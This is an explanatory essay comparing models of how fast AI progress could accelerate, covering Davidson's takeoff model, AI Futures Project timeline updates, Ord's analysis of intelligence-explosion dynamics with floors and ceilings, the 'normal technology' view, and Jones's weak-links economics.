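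The multipliers were 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for an AI researcher far beyond any human, and 2,000 for superintelligence. The central guesses for the three steps between them were about 4, 19 and 95 years of human work. If the multiplier rises smoothly during each step, the steps take roughly 5, 3.5 and 2 months. The last step then accounts for four-fifths of the 118 years of progress but only a fifth of the time. This forecast puts even more of the progress near the end than Davidson's does, because it continues well past human-level research.

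In December 2025 the group replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, a fuller simulation. It has three main milestones, two of which depend on what a company would choose to give up:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
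- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

An Automated Coder would speed up coding far more than research. In the model's median case, it makes coding 32 times faster, but researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill the group calls research taste, and wait for the results. The old takeoff forecast gave a superhuman coder a pace multiplier of only 5.

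At first the model used time horizons, METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI became about a year and a half earlier. They made these changes partly because time horizons had been doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by a new AI model, and he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

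Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other ways to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, based on company revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They preferred uplift. Their simple version of the method uses Kokotajlo's estimates that uplift was 2 at the time, that an Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

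The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. The same method gives 13 months if uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, and 44 months if it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound.

Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Lifland each combined the methods and added their own judgement. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three assumed that developers go as fast as they technically can. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it comes after October 2070. The August model also requires a new training run before an improved algorithm can produce a better AI system, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

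By November the forecasts had moved much further. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, there had been less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by then. In August Kokotajlo had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

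These dates leave much less time between milestones. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was about a year after his median for the Automated Coder. In November, the forecasters gave substantial odds that TED-AI would arrive in the same year as the Superhuman AI Researcher.

The 2027 date is based on several estimates. In the simulated futures where AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May moved the date later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 between May and November was slower than the rise in most of those futures. A straight-line extension of recent gains in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that AI researchers reported for their own work gave mid-2028.

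Earlier checks against *AI 2027* were less dramatic. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. These findings can both be true because the first concerns results so far, while the second concerns how fast new results are arriving.

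### Two simpler ways to draw the curve

The economist Li Gan uses a much smaller model of the same period. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, capability runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI, and the pace is the product of two factors:

rate of change of F = φ(F) × (research compute)^0.5

F is capability, and φ(F) is how productive research is with AI of that capability. Gan assumes that φ rises tenfold between the two milestones and that compute doubles every six months. Research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles only once a year and increases 2.8-fold over the 18-month window. Together, the two factors make progress about 28 times faster at the end of the window than at the beginning. Capability takes about 15 months to get halfway to TED-AI and about three more to get the rest of the way.

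Growth in compute explains part of this late rise, and AI's contribution to research explains the rest. If φ stayed at its initial value while compute still grew, the window would last 30 months and capability would pass the halfway point after 69% of it. With AI's help, the halfway point comes after 84%.

Gan calls these numbers a scenario, not an estimate, and takes the 18 months from the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that AI makes research ten times as productive, so his model shows what would follow from that rise but provides no evidence that it will happen.

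Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, simulates the whole economy in its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model (2025). As in Davidson's model, more effective compute lets AI do more tasks. The models differ mainly in how they determine investment. Davidson assumes that investment jumps once the world "wakes up" to AI, which in his model happens when AI could do about 6% of cognitive tasks. In GATE, investors look ahead and choose how much output to consume and how much to put into ordinary capital, chips and research.

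If investors foresee full automation, they have a reason to spend heavily long before it arrives, which brings some of the change forward. With its default settings, GATE implied that investing about $25 trillion in AI in 2025 would have been worthwhile, far more than investors actually spent. Real investors were less certain of the payoff, or less able to spend so much at once, than the simulated ones. GATE is more useful for showing how expectations could change the timing of growth than for forecasting when growth will rise.

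### When the pace doubles

The next table shows the share of each window that passes before progress is twice as fast as at the start. The shares are calculated from the figures above. For Davidson, they are interpolated between the median doubling times, which come from different simulated runs. The table omits GATE because it concerns growth across the economy, which can stay slow for years after research speeds up.

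| Model | What speeds up | Window | Length | Share before the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Efficiency of algorithms | AI able to do 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 2.9 years | 40–45% |
| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast (2025) | Overall AI progress | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | 10 months | 30% |
| AI Futures Project, simple method (August 2026) | Coding | August 2026 to Automated Coder | 21 months | 37% |
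| Gan (2026) | Capability | Automated Coder to TED-AI | 18 months | 39% |

In all four simulations, the pace of research doubles before the middle of the window, and most of the acceleration comes afterwards. In Gan's simulation, the pace takes seven months to double, then rises another 14-fold in the remaining eleven. Only 12% of the gain in capability has occurred by the time the pace has doubled. Someone who could measure the pace of research would therefore get a fairly early warning, before capability had risen much.

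The close agreement is weak evidence, because the models share assumptions and some of the same forecasters' guesses. The result also depends on what the model includes. The rough calculation for Davidson's window counts only the benefit of people moving to the remaining tasks, and in it the pace doubles after 75% of the window. The doubling comes earlier if the number of AI workers grows and spending on research increases.

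### Why the pace rises late, and the objections

The assumption that AI eventually does every research task matters most. If automating a fraction f of tasks speeds up research by a factor of 1/(1 − f), the boost is fivefold at 80% and twentyfold at 95%, and it grows without limit as f approaches 100%. If AI remained unable to do a few tasks for years, progress would speed up and then settle at a faster pace, without the steep rise at the end.

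Davidson's full model limits this effect with a number called ρ (rho), which describes how well extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage of work on others. If AI does half the tasks and there are unlimited copies of it, total output can rise eightfold at his preferred value of −0.5, fourfold at −1, and twofold with no substitution at all. He chose −0.5 by comparison with other parts of the economy, but none of them has ever had 100 million researchers.

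Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten tried different settings in the online version of the model and found it hard to get rid of the explosion by changing a single input. It disappeared if extra researchers added almost nothing to progress, or if the tasks that AI couldn't do held up nearly everything else. It also disappeared when all the inputs were set to Davidson's conservative values. Alexander thought the extreme settings were a poor match for ordinary economies, but he allowed that AI research might be an unusual case.

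Physical equipment could be a tighter limit than human labor. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI workers with no additional machinery would raise world output only about sixfold, but would make progress in chip research about 100 times faster. He calls these figures wild guesses. In research on algorithms, the equivalent limit is computing power for experiments. A tighter limit would slow progress more at the end of the takeoff than at the beginning.

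Another criticism is that the model leaves out the ordinary delays of introducing a technology. Davidson accepts this, and lengthened most of his estimates by about 30% to allow for slow adoption, data gathering, and the time people need to move to new tasks. But he expects the delays to be shorter in AI research than elsewhere, because an AI company can use its own systems without persuading customers and has fewer regulators to satisfy. His model also has no explicit account of why firms invest, which GATE adds.

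Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object that the smooth curve leaves out the main danger, which is that a new kind of AI might need far less computing power than today's methods and jump across the gap. Davidson puts the chance of a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress at about 6%. Mostly because of this possibility, he raised his odds of a takeoff lasting less than a year by about ten percentage points. Such a jump would put even more of the change at the end, and people could not foresee it from the earlier pace of progress.

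The dates in these models have been much less reliable than the shape of the curve. Davidson's median dates were 2043 for AI able to do every cognitive task and about 2036 for the "wake-up" in investment, but by 2023 Alexander was already asking whether the wake-up had happened. Davidson's dates assume that training such AI would take about 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. When he lowered this to about 10^31, the median date for such AI fell to 2033 and the median window shrank from 2.9 years to 1.7. If the AI Futures Project's dates are plausible, the window is therefore likely to be shorter than Davidson's headline figure.

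Mowshowitz is more cautious about 2027, but he would be surprised if developers went at full speed and had nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028. He thinks the forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the speed of their own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues had considered such claims in April but gave them only a little weight, because many other researchers expected slower progress.

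Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was wrong about 2026, but they reached no firm conclusion about why. The February 2027 result comes from the few simulated futures that happened to match the new estimate. If those futures matched for the wrong reason, for example because their coding speed-up was right but their research taste was too high, they are a poor guide to the following year. The straight-line extrapolations avoid that problem, but they assume that research taste and automation will keep improving at their recent rate, even as AI takes on the parts of research that have so far been hardest to automate.

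## The view that progress speeds up and then levels off

Most of the simulations of automated research stop soon after AI can do all the research, while the pace of progress is still rising. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord looks further ahead and thinks the pace could stop rising well before capability does.

Ord describes how an intelligence explosion would behave if one began. But according to the summary of an interview Robert Wiblin recorded with him in July 2026, he thinks AI that improves AI probably won't set one off, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. The forecasters who now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 disagree with him about timing, but his argument about the shape of the curve doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

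### Faster than exponential, with no end date

In the growth equation with an exponent p, anything faster than exponential is hyperbolic and heads for infinity on a finite date. Ord points out that this follows from using a power of A. He replaces A^p with an unspecified function f:

rate of change of A = f(A)

A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the time A needs to climb from its starting value A₀ to infinity:

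t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, A becomes infinite at a finite time. With f(A) = A² and a start at 1, the total is 1. With f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite, so A eventually passes every level but is finite on every date. Growth in this case is still faster than any exponential.

This kind of growth is double-exponential, meaning the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Suppose the number of doublings since A was 1 doubles every year. If A is 2 now, it will be 4 in a year, then 16, 256, 65,536 and, after five years, about 4.3 billion. Each doubling is shorter than the last, but the doubling times shrink only about as fast as the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose sum has no limit. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor each time, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

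The roboticist Hans Moravec had explored this boundary earlier in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), which modelled computers that produce knowledge and knowledge that makes computers faster. Knowledge grew exponentially if computer speed was proportional to knowledge, but it reached infinity on a finite date if speed was proportional to the square of knowledge. His follow-up, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), showed that any exponent above 1 gives such an end date. An exponent of 1.1 puts it at time 10, and an exponent of 1.01 puts it at time 100. If speed was instead proportional to knowledge multiplied by its logarithm, growth was double exponential with no end date, but squaring the logarithm brought the end date back.

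The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the logarithm was the more realistic choice. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, quotes his reasoning that a network with twice as many users serves twice as many people but is worth only slightly more to each. Ord independently reached the same formula. If each of A AI researchers makes a contribution that rises with the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another, total progress is proportional to A log A.

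This case is narrow, and Ord accepts that duplicated work or increasingly difficult discoveries could easily push growth out of it. Sandberg finds a weakness on the other side, in a model Kurzweil had earlier used to derive double-exponential growth. The model assumed that computing resources grow at a steady exponential rate regardless of knowledge. If more knowledge also made those resources grow faster, the end date would return. Ord says he would treat the whole possibility as a footnote if AI really improved continuously.

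### Why the length of each round matters

AI improves in rounds. Each system helps to design and train the next, which can't contribute until it exists. Ord compares this with audio feedback between a microphone and its speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap before the microphone can pick it up again. People barely hear such short steps, but a round of AI development can last months or years. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

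Suppose each round adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. In the continuous version, A would be infinite by the end of the first round. With rounds of fixed length, A stays finite, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each one adds a finite amount. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches infinity on a finite date only if it meets two conditions:

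- **The generation times have a finite sum.** Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes concern infinitely many steps in a finite time. Without it, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date.
- **The gains have no finite limit.** If all the gains together came to less than 100, for instance, A could never rise by more than 100, however many rounds there were.

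Together the conditions are also sufficient, since infinitely many rounds then finish by a certain date and carry A past every level before it.

More growth per round cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. If the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, A grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n, A does become infinite, but only after a very long time. Moravec had found the same threshold in his work on successively faster generations of computers. If the first generation takes two years and the nth is n times as fast as the first, the times are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, and their sum has no limit. If the nth is n² times as fast, all the generations together take about 3.3 years.

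A hyperbola can fit AI progress only while the rounds keep getting shorter, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could shorten them indefinitely.

### Solomonoff's example with a floor

In Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the cost of computing halves every four years. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the work goes twice as fast and the cost halves every two years. He wrote this as two equations:

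dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = a × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with the human community as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and a is set so that x doubles every four years if c stays at 1. R is yearly spending on AI researchers, as a fraction of what it would cost at the start to match the whole human community.

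Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after about 4.6 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. If R is 0.1, his equations imply that the community takes about 5.3 years to double, 9.8 to grow tenfold and 10.9 to grow a hundredfold. He thought the equations break down near the date when c becomes infinite, because cheaper computing had always depended on new inventions such as the transistor. But he thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

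In Ord's simpler version, each doubling takes half as long as the last, starting from two years, and A is infinite after four. Each doubling is one round, so the generation times meet the Zeno condition. If no round can take less than three months, the first four doublings still end after 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years. The fifth would have taken six weeks but now takes three months, as does every later one, so growth continues at four doublings a year. At the end of year four, A is 32 instead of infinite, and a year later it is 512.

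The steady pace depends on the floor and also on the assumption that each round still brings one doubling. Suppose instead that researchers keep thinking faster and only have to wait until the end of each three-month round to use what they have found. When A is 16, they work 16 times as fast as at the start and find two doublings' worth of improvements in one round. That raises A to 64, so they find eight doublings' worth in the next round and 2,048 doublings' worth in the one after. A would still be finite on every date, but it would grow much faster than a steady exponential.

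Ord finds a fixed percentage gain per round "quite plausible", but offers little argument for it. It would hold if the obstacle that keeps rounds from getting shorter also limited how much people or machines could learn in each round, but not if the obstacle only caused a delay. Ord also mentions a slower case, in which each round adds a fixed amount and growth eventually becomes linear.

### Four phases

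Combining a floor on generation time with a ceiling on capability gives Ord's sequence of phases. At first, people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over, the generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the generations are about as short as they can be, capability grows exponentially at machine speed. Finally, capability nears the ceiling and levels off.

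Only the second of these phases is superexponential, and no single hyperbola fits all of it. The growth rate has to stop rising at the end of the phase, so its yearly increases shrink before then.

A worked example shows when the change happens. It uses the same doublings and three-month floor, treats the two-year doubling as human speed, and adds a ceiling at 2,048 times the starting level. From year 3.5, growth follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, in which the growth rate falls in proportion to the room left below the ceiling. By year seven, A is within 2% of the ceiling.

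| Year | What happens next | A | Doublings per year | Share of all doublings | Share of the absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human-speed growth | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Rounds shorten | 2 | 1 | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 3.5 | Machine-speed growth | 8 | 4 | 27% | 0.3% |
| 4.5 | Machine-speed growth | 121 | 3.8 | 63% | 6% |
| 5.5 | Growth slows | 1,026 | 2 | 91% | 51% |
| 7 | Plateau | 2,017 | under 0.1 | 100% | 100% |

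The entire eightfold rise in pace comes between years 2 and 3.5, around the middle of the process. Half the doublings are complete shortly after year 4, and half the absolute gain at about year 5.5. The last tenth of the window contains 1% of the doublings and 8% of the absolute gain. By comparison, on a hyperbola with ten doublings and an exponent of 2, the last tenth contains 67% of the doublings.

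Here too, the distribution depends on where the window ends. If it ends at year 5.5, its last tenth contains 15% of the doublings and 64% of the absolute gain. The absolute change would then look heavily back-loaded, even though the pace stopped rising two years earlier.

Hanson's series of growth eras, described earlier, is a possible precedent. Sandberg notes that this model puts something like a logistic limit on how far the growth rate rises within each era, but no limit on growth itself. This is the same shape as Ord's first three phases, though Hanson's model concerns whole economies and relies on the same weak early data.

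### What could set the floor

Generation times vary widely. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that feeds it instructions and connects it to tools, in seconds. Better pretraining, the initial training on a large amount of data, takes months to develop. A successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the very short rounds to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because an agent that only rewrites its own scaffold still runs on the same model.

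*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives more detailed estimates. Training a leading AI model takes about three months. Factories can begin printing a new chip design within weeks, but would need about a year to print as many chips as already exist. New chip factories take years to build. Davidson et al. therefore expect software to improve first and most suddenly. Experiments can also add delays, because some new algorithms show their full value only in large models.

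None of these times is fixed. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that retraining makes progress accelerate more gradually but does not stop the acceleration. A company that doubles the efficiency of training can train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought estimates that AI software has to double in efficiency about five times before research on it goes twice as fast. Halving the training time as well takes one more doubling, so the whole round becomes twice as fast after about six.

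Retraining delays progress more if AI takes over research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one version of Forethought's simple simulation, software efficiency goes to infinity after five months if no retraining is needed, 10 months if the initial training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if it lasts 100 days. The note assumes that companies can split training across enough chips at once, and says retraining could slow progress much more if they can't. The simulation also sets no minimum length for a round of training, so it can't show that rounds would keep getting shorter.

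But on these figures, a lot could happen before a floor took effect. If no training run can take less than a week, going from 100 days to that floor requires almost four halvings. At six doublings of software efficiency per halving, that is about 23 doublings, or an eight-million-fold gain. Forethought thinks the number of doublings needed to double the pace of research could be as low as two instead of five, and even then the gain would be nearly three-thousandfold. If the floor is this low, the part of the curve that resembles a hyperbola could cover most of the change that matters to people, and the steady phase might begin only after AI had far surpassed humans. Ord notes that a hyperbola that fits for only a short time could still fit over a huge range of capability.

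If the floor is closer to three months, training runs have little room to shrink. The two sides differ mainly on this point, and a general proof about infinite sums can't settle it. Ord wants AI companies to measure their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers, and perhaps report them to regulators.

### What could set the ceiling

The highest possible ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Ord thinks progress may stop well short of that limit. Silicon chips and neural networks could each reach their best design far below what physics allows. A system might also become so large or complicated that each improvement made it harder to improve further.

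Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude (a factor of ten trillion) before reaching practical limits. Better chip technology could add about six more, and making more chips about five. If each thousandfold increase counts as one jump the size of that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, software alone would produce roughly four such jumps.

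The figure for software is very uncertain. In the discussion of a related paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson said he based the limit on interviews about how far efficiency could rise above the human brain's. He agreed that the paper's range was much too narrow and that it should have given more weight to very dramatic explosions.

The height of the ceiling also affects when the pace rises. Thirteen orders of magnitude are about 43 doublings. At four doublings a year, the machine-speed phase in the example would last about ten years instead of two, and the pace would stop rising a quarter of the way through the window.

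Training data could stop progress at a lower level. People have written down little about some skills, and much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord warns that performance may plateau where answers can't be checked this way, even with unlimited computing power. A measure of efficiency could then rise without limit while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

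In a separate essay on data, Forethought accepts that better data will be harder to get once AI surpasses the human experts who now supply it. AI will also have to master techniques it has just invented, without the kind of tutorials and example code it used to learn older ones. Forethought argues that these problems slow every step by roughly the same proportion. Progress would then be slower, but if each step would have been shorter than the one before, it still would be. The argument would fail if good data became steadily harder to make as AI improved.

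### A steady pace can still be dangerous

Progress that levels off may still be dangerous. In the example with a three-month floor, the steady phase is eight times as fast as human research. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up, with no other change in the curve, would bring many of the dangers of an explosion. AI capabilities might advance faster than safety research, and governments would have less time to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. A company's three-month lead over its nearest rival would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

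Solomonoff had a similar worry about a scientific community a hundred times the size of 1985's. He listed what the previous hundred years had brought, including relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers, and asked readers to imagine it all arriving in one year. Ord's suggested precautions include limits on how much capability may increase in a month and compulsory pauses whenever AI reaches certain levels.

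## The view that progress stays spread out over decades

The two previous views disagree about how long AI progress will keep accelerating, but both include a few years when progress is many times faster than today. Other people expect no such years, or expect them only inside AI companies. They think AI may change the economy as much as electricity did, and take about as long.

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and industries reorganize around them. They argue that even if AI made the first stage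 much faster, the others would take as long as people, firms and regulators need.

### Forty years of electric motors

Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882. A steam-powered factory of that time had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand within reach of the shaft, and many factories had several floors to keep the shafts short. The whole shaft had to turn even when only one machine was in use.

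The first factory owners to switch to electricity replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else alone, which saved little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, in a light single-storey building, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest. But owners had to put up a new building, retrain their workers and find out by trial and error how to organize production, so those whose old factories still ran well had little reason to hurry.

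According to the economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, and took roughly two more decades to reach half. The shift gained momentum only during the First World War, when electricity became much cheaper. David called it "a long-delayed and far from automatic business", a line Rinehart (2026) quoted in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee.

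An S-curve drawn through 5% in 1899 and 50% in 1919 takes 40 years to go from 5% to 95%. About 70% of that change falls in the middle twenty years, and only 4% in the last four. The share rises fastest at the midpoint, by less than four percentage points a year, whereas a hyperbola is steepest at the end of the window.

Productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, and David credited electric motors with about half of the jump. Before that, electricity had little visible effect on productivity for almost forty years after Edison's power stations. So electrification is better evidence for a long delay before the benefits arrive than for an even spread of them. But the acceleration was only a few percentage points a year, in one sector, for about a decade.

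Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar obstacles, and stricter ones wherever mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that the software company Epic sold to hospitals. Epic had reported good results, but when outside researchers checked the tool at one hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases. They also distinguish between trying AI and relying on it. According to one survey, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

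AI might spread faster than motors did because it can do some of the work of adoption. People had to redesign factories around motors, but an AI system that can do an engineer's or a manager's work could plan the reorganization and write the software for it. New companies could also start out with AI workers and take customers from firms that were slow to change. Even if all this made adoption four times as fast, going from 5% to 95% would still take ten years, more than three times Davidson's median window of 2.9 years.

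Narayanan and Kapoor think that some of the slowest steps don't depend on how much intelligence is available. A regulator has to approve a system, for example, and its users have to find out how it fails in practice. This argument is convincing for hospitals and power stations, but much less so for software firms, which can test a new tool in an afternoon and go back to the old one if it fails.

They also accept a limit to the comparison with electricity. In November 2025 they wrote an essay with several of the *AI 2027* forecasters, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon anyone will build such a system.

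### When half the tasks become free

Slow adoption can delay a burst of growth without preventing it. The economist Charles Jones gives a reason output might grow slowly even after firms have adopted AI wherever it works. Most products depend on many tasks, and doing some of them very well doesn't make up for doing others badly. He calls the tasks that slow down the rest "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

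Suppose output depends on two groups of tasks, each accounting for half of all costs. Let A and B be the amounts of work done in each group, both starting at 1. A standard formula for tasks that are poor substitutes is

1/output = ½ × 1/A + ½ × 1/B

Output also starts at 1. If the first group becomes free and unlimited, 1/A shrinks to zero, which leaves 1/output = ½. Output is then 2, so making half of all tasks free only doubles the size of the economy. Most of that gain comes early, since a tenfold increase in A already raises output to 1.82.

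How much output rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is another way of expressing Davidson's ρ. It is 0.5 in this example, the same as a ρ of −1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general rule. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs become free, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes weak links matter more.

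| Share of costs that becomes free | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the software industry) | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 20 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 7.2 |

The second row is the most surprising. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, earns about a third of national income. Yet at their preferred σ, output would rise by less than a fifth even if AI did all of this work for free.

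These figures leave out a large effect because they hold the amount of other work fixed. In the two-group example, if everyone whose work became free moved to the second group, B would double and output would reach 4, as it does in Davidson's model for the same σ. In the cognitive case, if former office workers took the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at a σ of 0.3 would be about 48%. This is much larger than a fifth, but spread over ten years it would add only about 4% a year to growth.

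### Jones's timescales

Jones and Tonetti compare this reasoning with American history. They estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept getting better at the tasks they already did, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most growth came from moving more tasks to machines, because weak links soon limited the gains from better machines at the old tasks.

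The weakest part of this estimate is the count of automated tasks, which comes from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and which the paper calls a "heroic measurement". On the paper's central figures, machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap falls to 0.1 percentage points a year.

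They then simulate the future, with automation speeding up research as well as production. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Output would take 28 years to double, so this would not be a takeoff by Christiano's definitions. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and simulated incomes become infinite around 2060.

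Most economists who reason this way expect small effects over the next few years. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist's commentary on the published version of Jones's essay, gives the timescale in its title. Jones and Tonetti cite two estimates from 2024 of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth over a decade. Daron Acemoglu's was under 0.1 percentage points, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's was 0.7. Both predate AI systems that could work for long on their own.

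The main objection to the weak-links argument is that, by its own arithmetic, weak links hold growth down for most of a takeoff but make the end steeper if automation reaches the last tasks. At a σ of 0.5, making the first half of all tasks free doubles output, while going from 90% of tasks to 99% multiplies it by ten. Jones and Tonetti agree that the explosion in their simulation occurs only when the last weak links disappear.

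If people keep even 5% of tasks forever, there is no explosion. At a σ of 0.3, automating everything else raises output 3.6-fold, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that these might include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. They expect people to keep doing such work for at least several decades, but can't tell from history whether people will do it forever. They therefore simulate different assumptions about the last few tasks.

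Critics mostly disagree with Jones about how soon those tasks will be automated. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to assume, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040 as a result. Jones's fastest scenario has growth of 13% a year, which is still more than four times the recent world rate.

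Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Coey quotes an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. The current version is still marked preliminary.

### Experiments that take time

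Testing ideas in the physical world may be one of the hardest weak links to remove. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. Chemists need days or weeks to make a candidate drug, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. Better reasoning can reduce the number of failed candidates, but it can't show today what a drug does to patients after five years.

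Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a simulation to study how much intelligence helps under such limits. An agent works through 100 hypotheses about the world, some of which it knows to be true at the start. Most scenarios also include three or nine useless hypotheses for every real one. The agent can test some hypotheses only after confirming others, as in a technology tree, and whether a hypothesis helps may depend on which others the agent has already adopted.

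At each step, the agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. An ordinary agent has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one has a β of 0.9. A test takes either agent 1 unit of time in digital settings and 100 in physical ones. In two scenarios, ten important hypotheses also need approval, which makes testing them 20 times slower in the digital setting and five times slower in the physical one. Luuk ran each scenario 100 times and measured how long the agents took to find every improvement they could reach.

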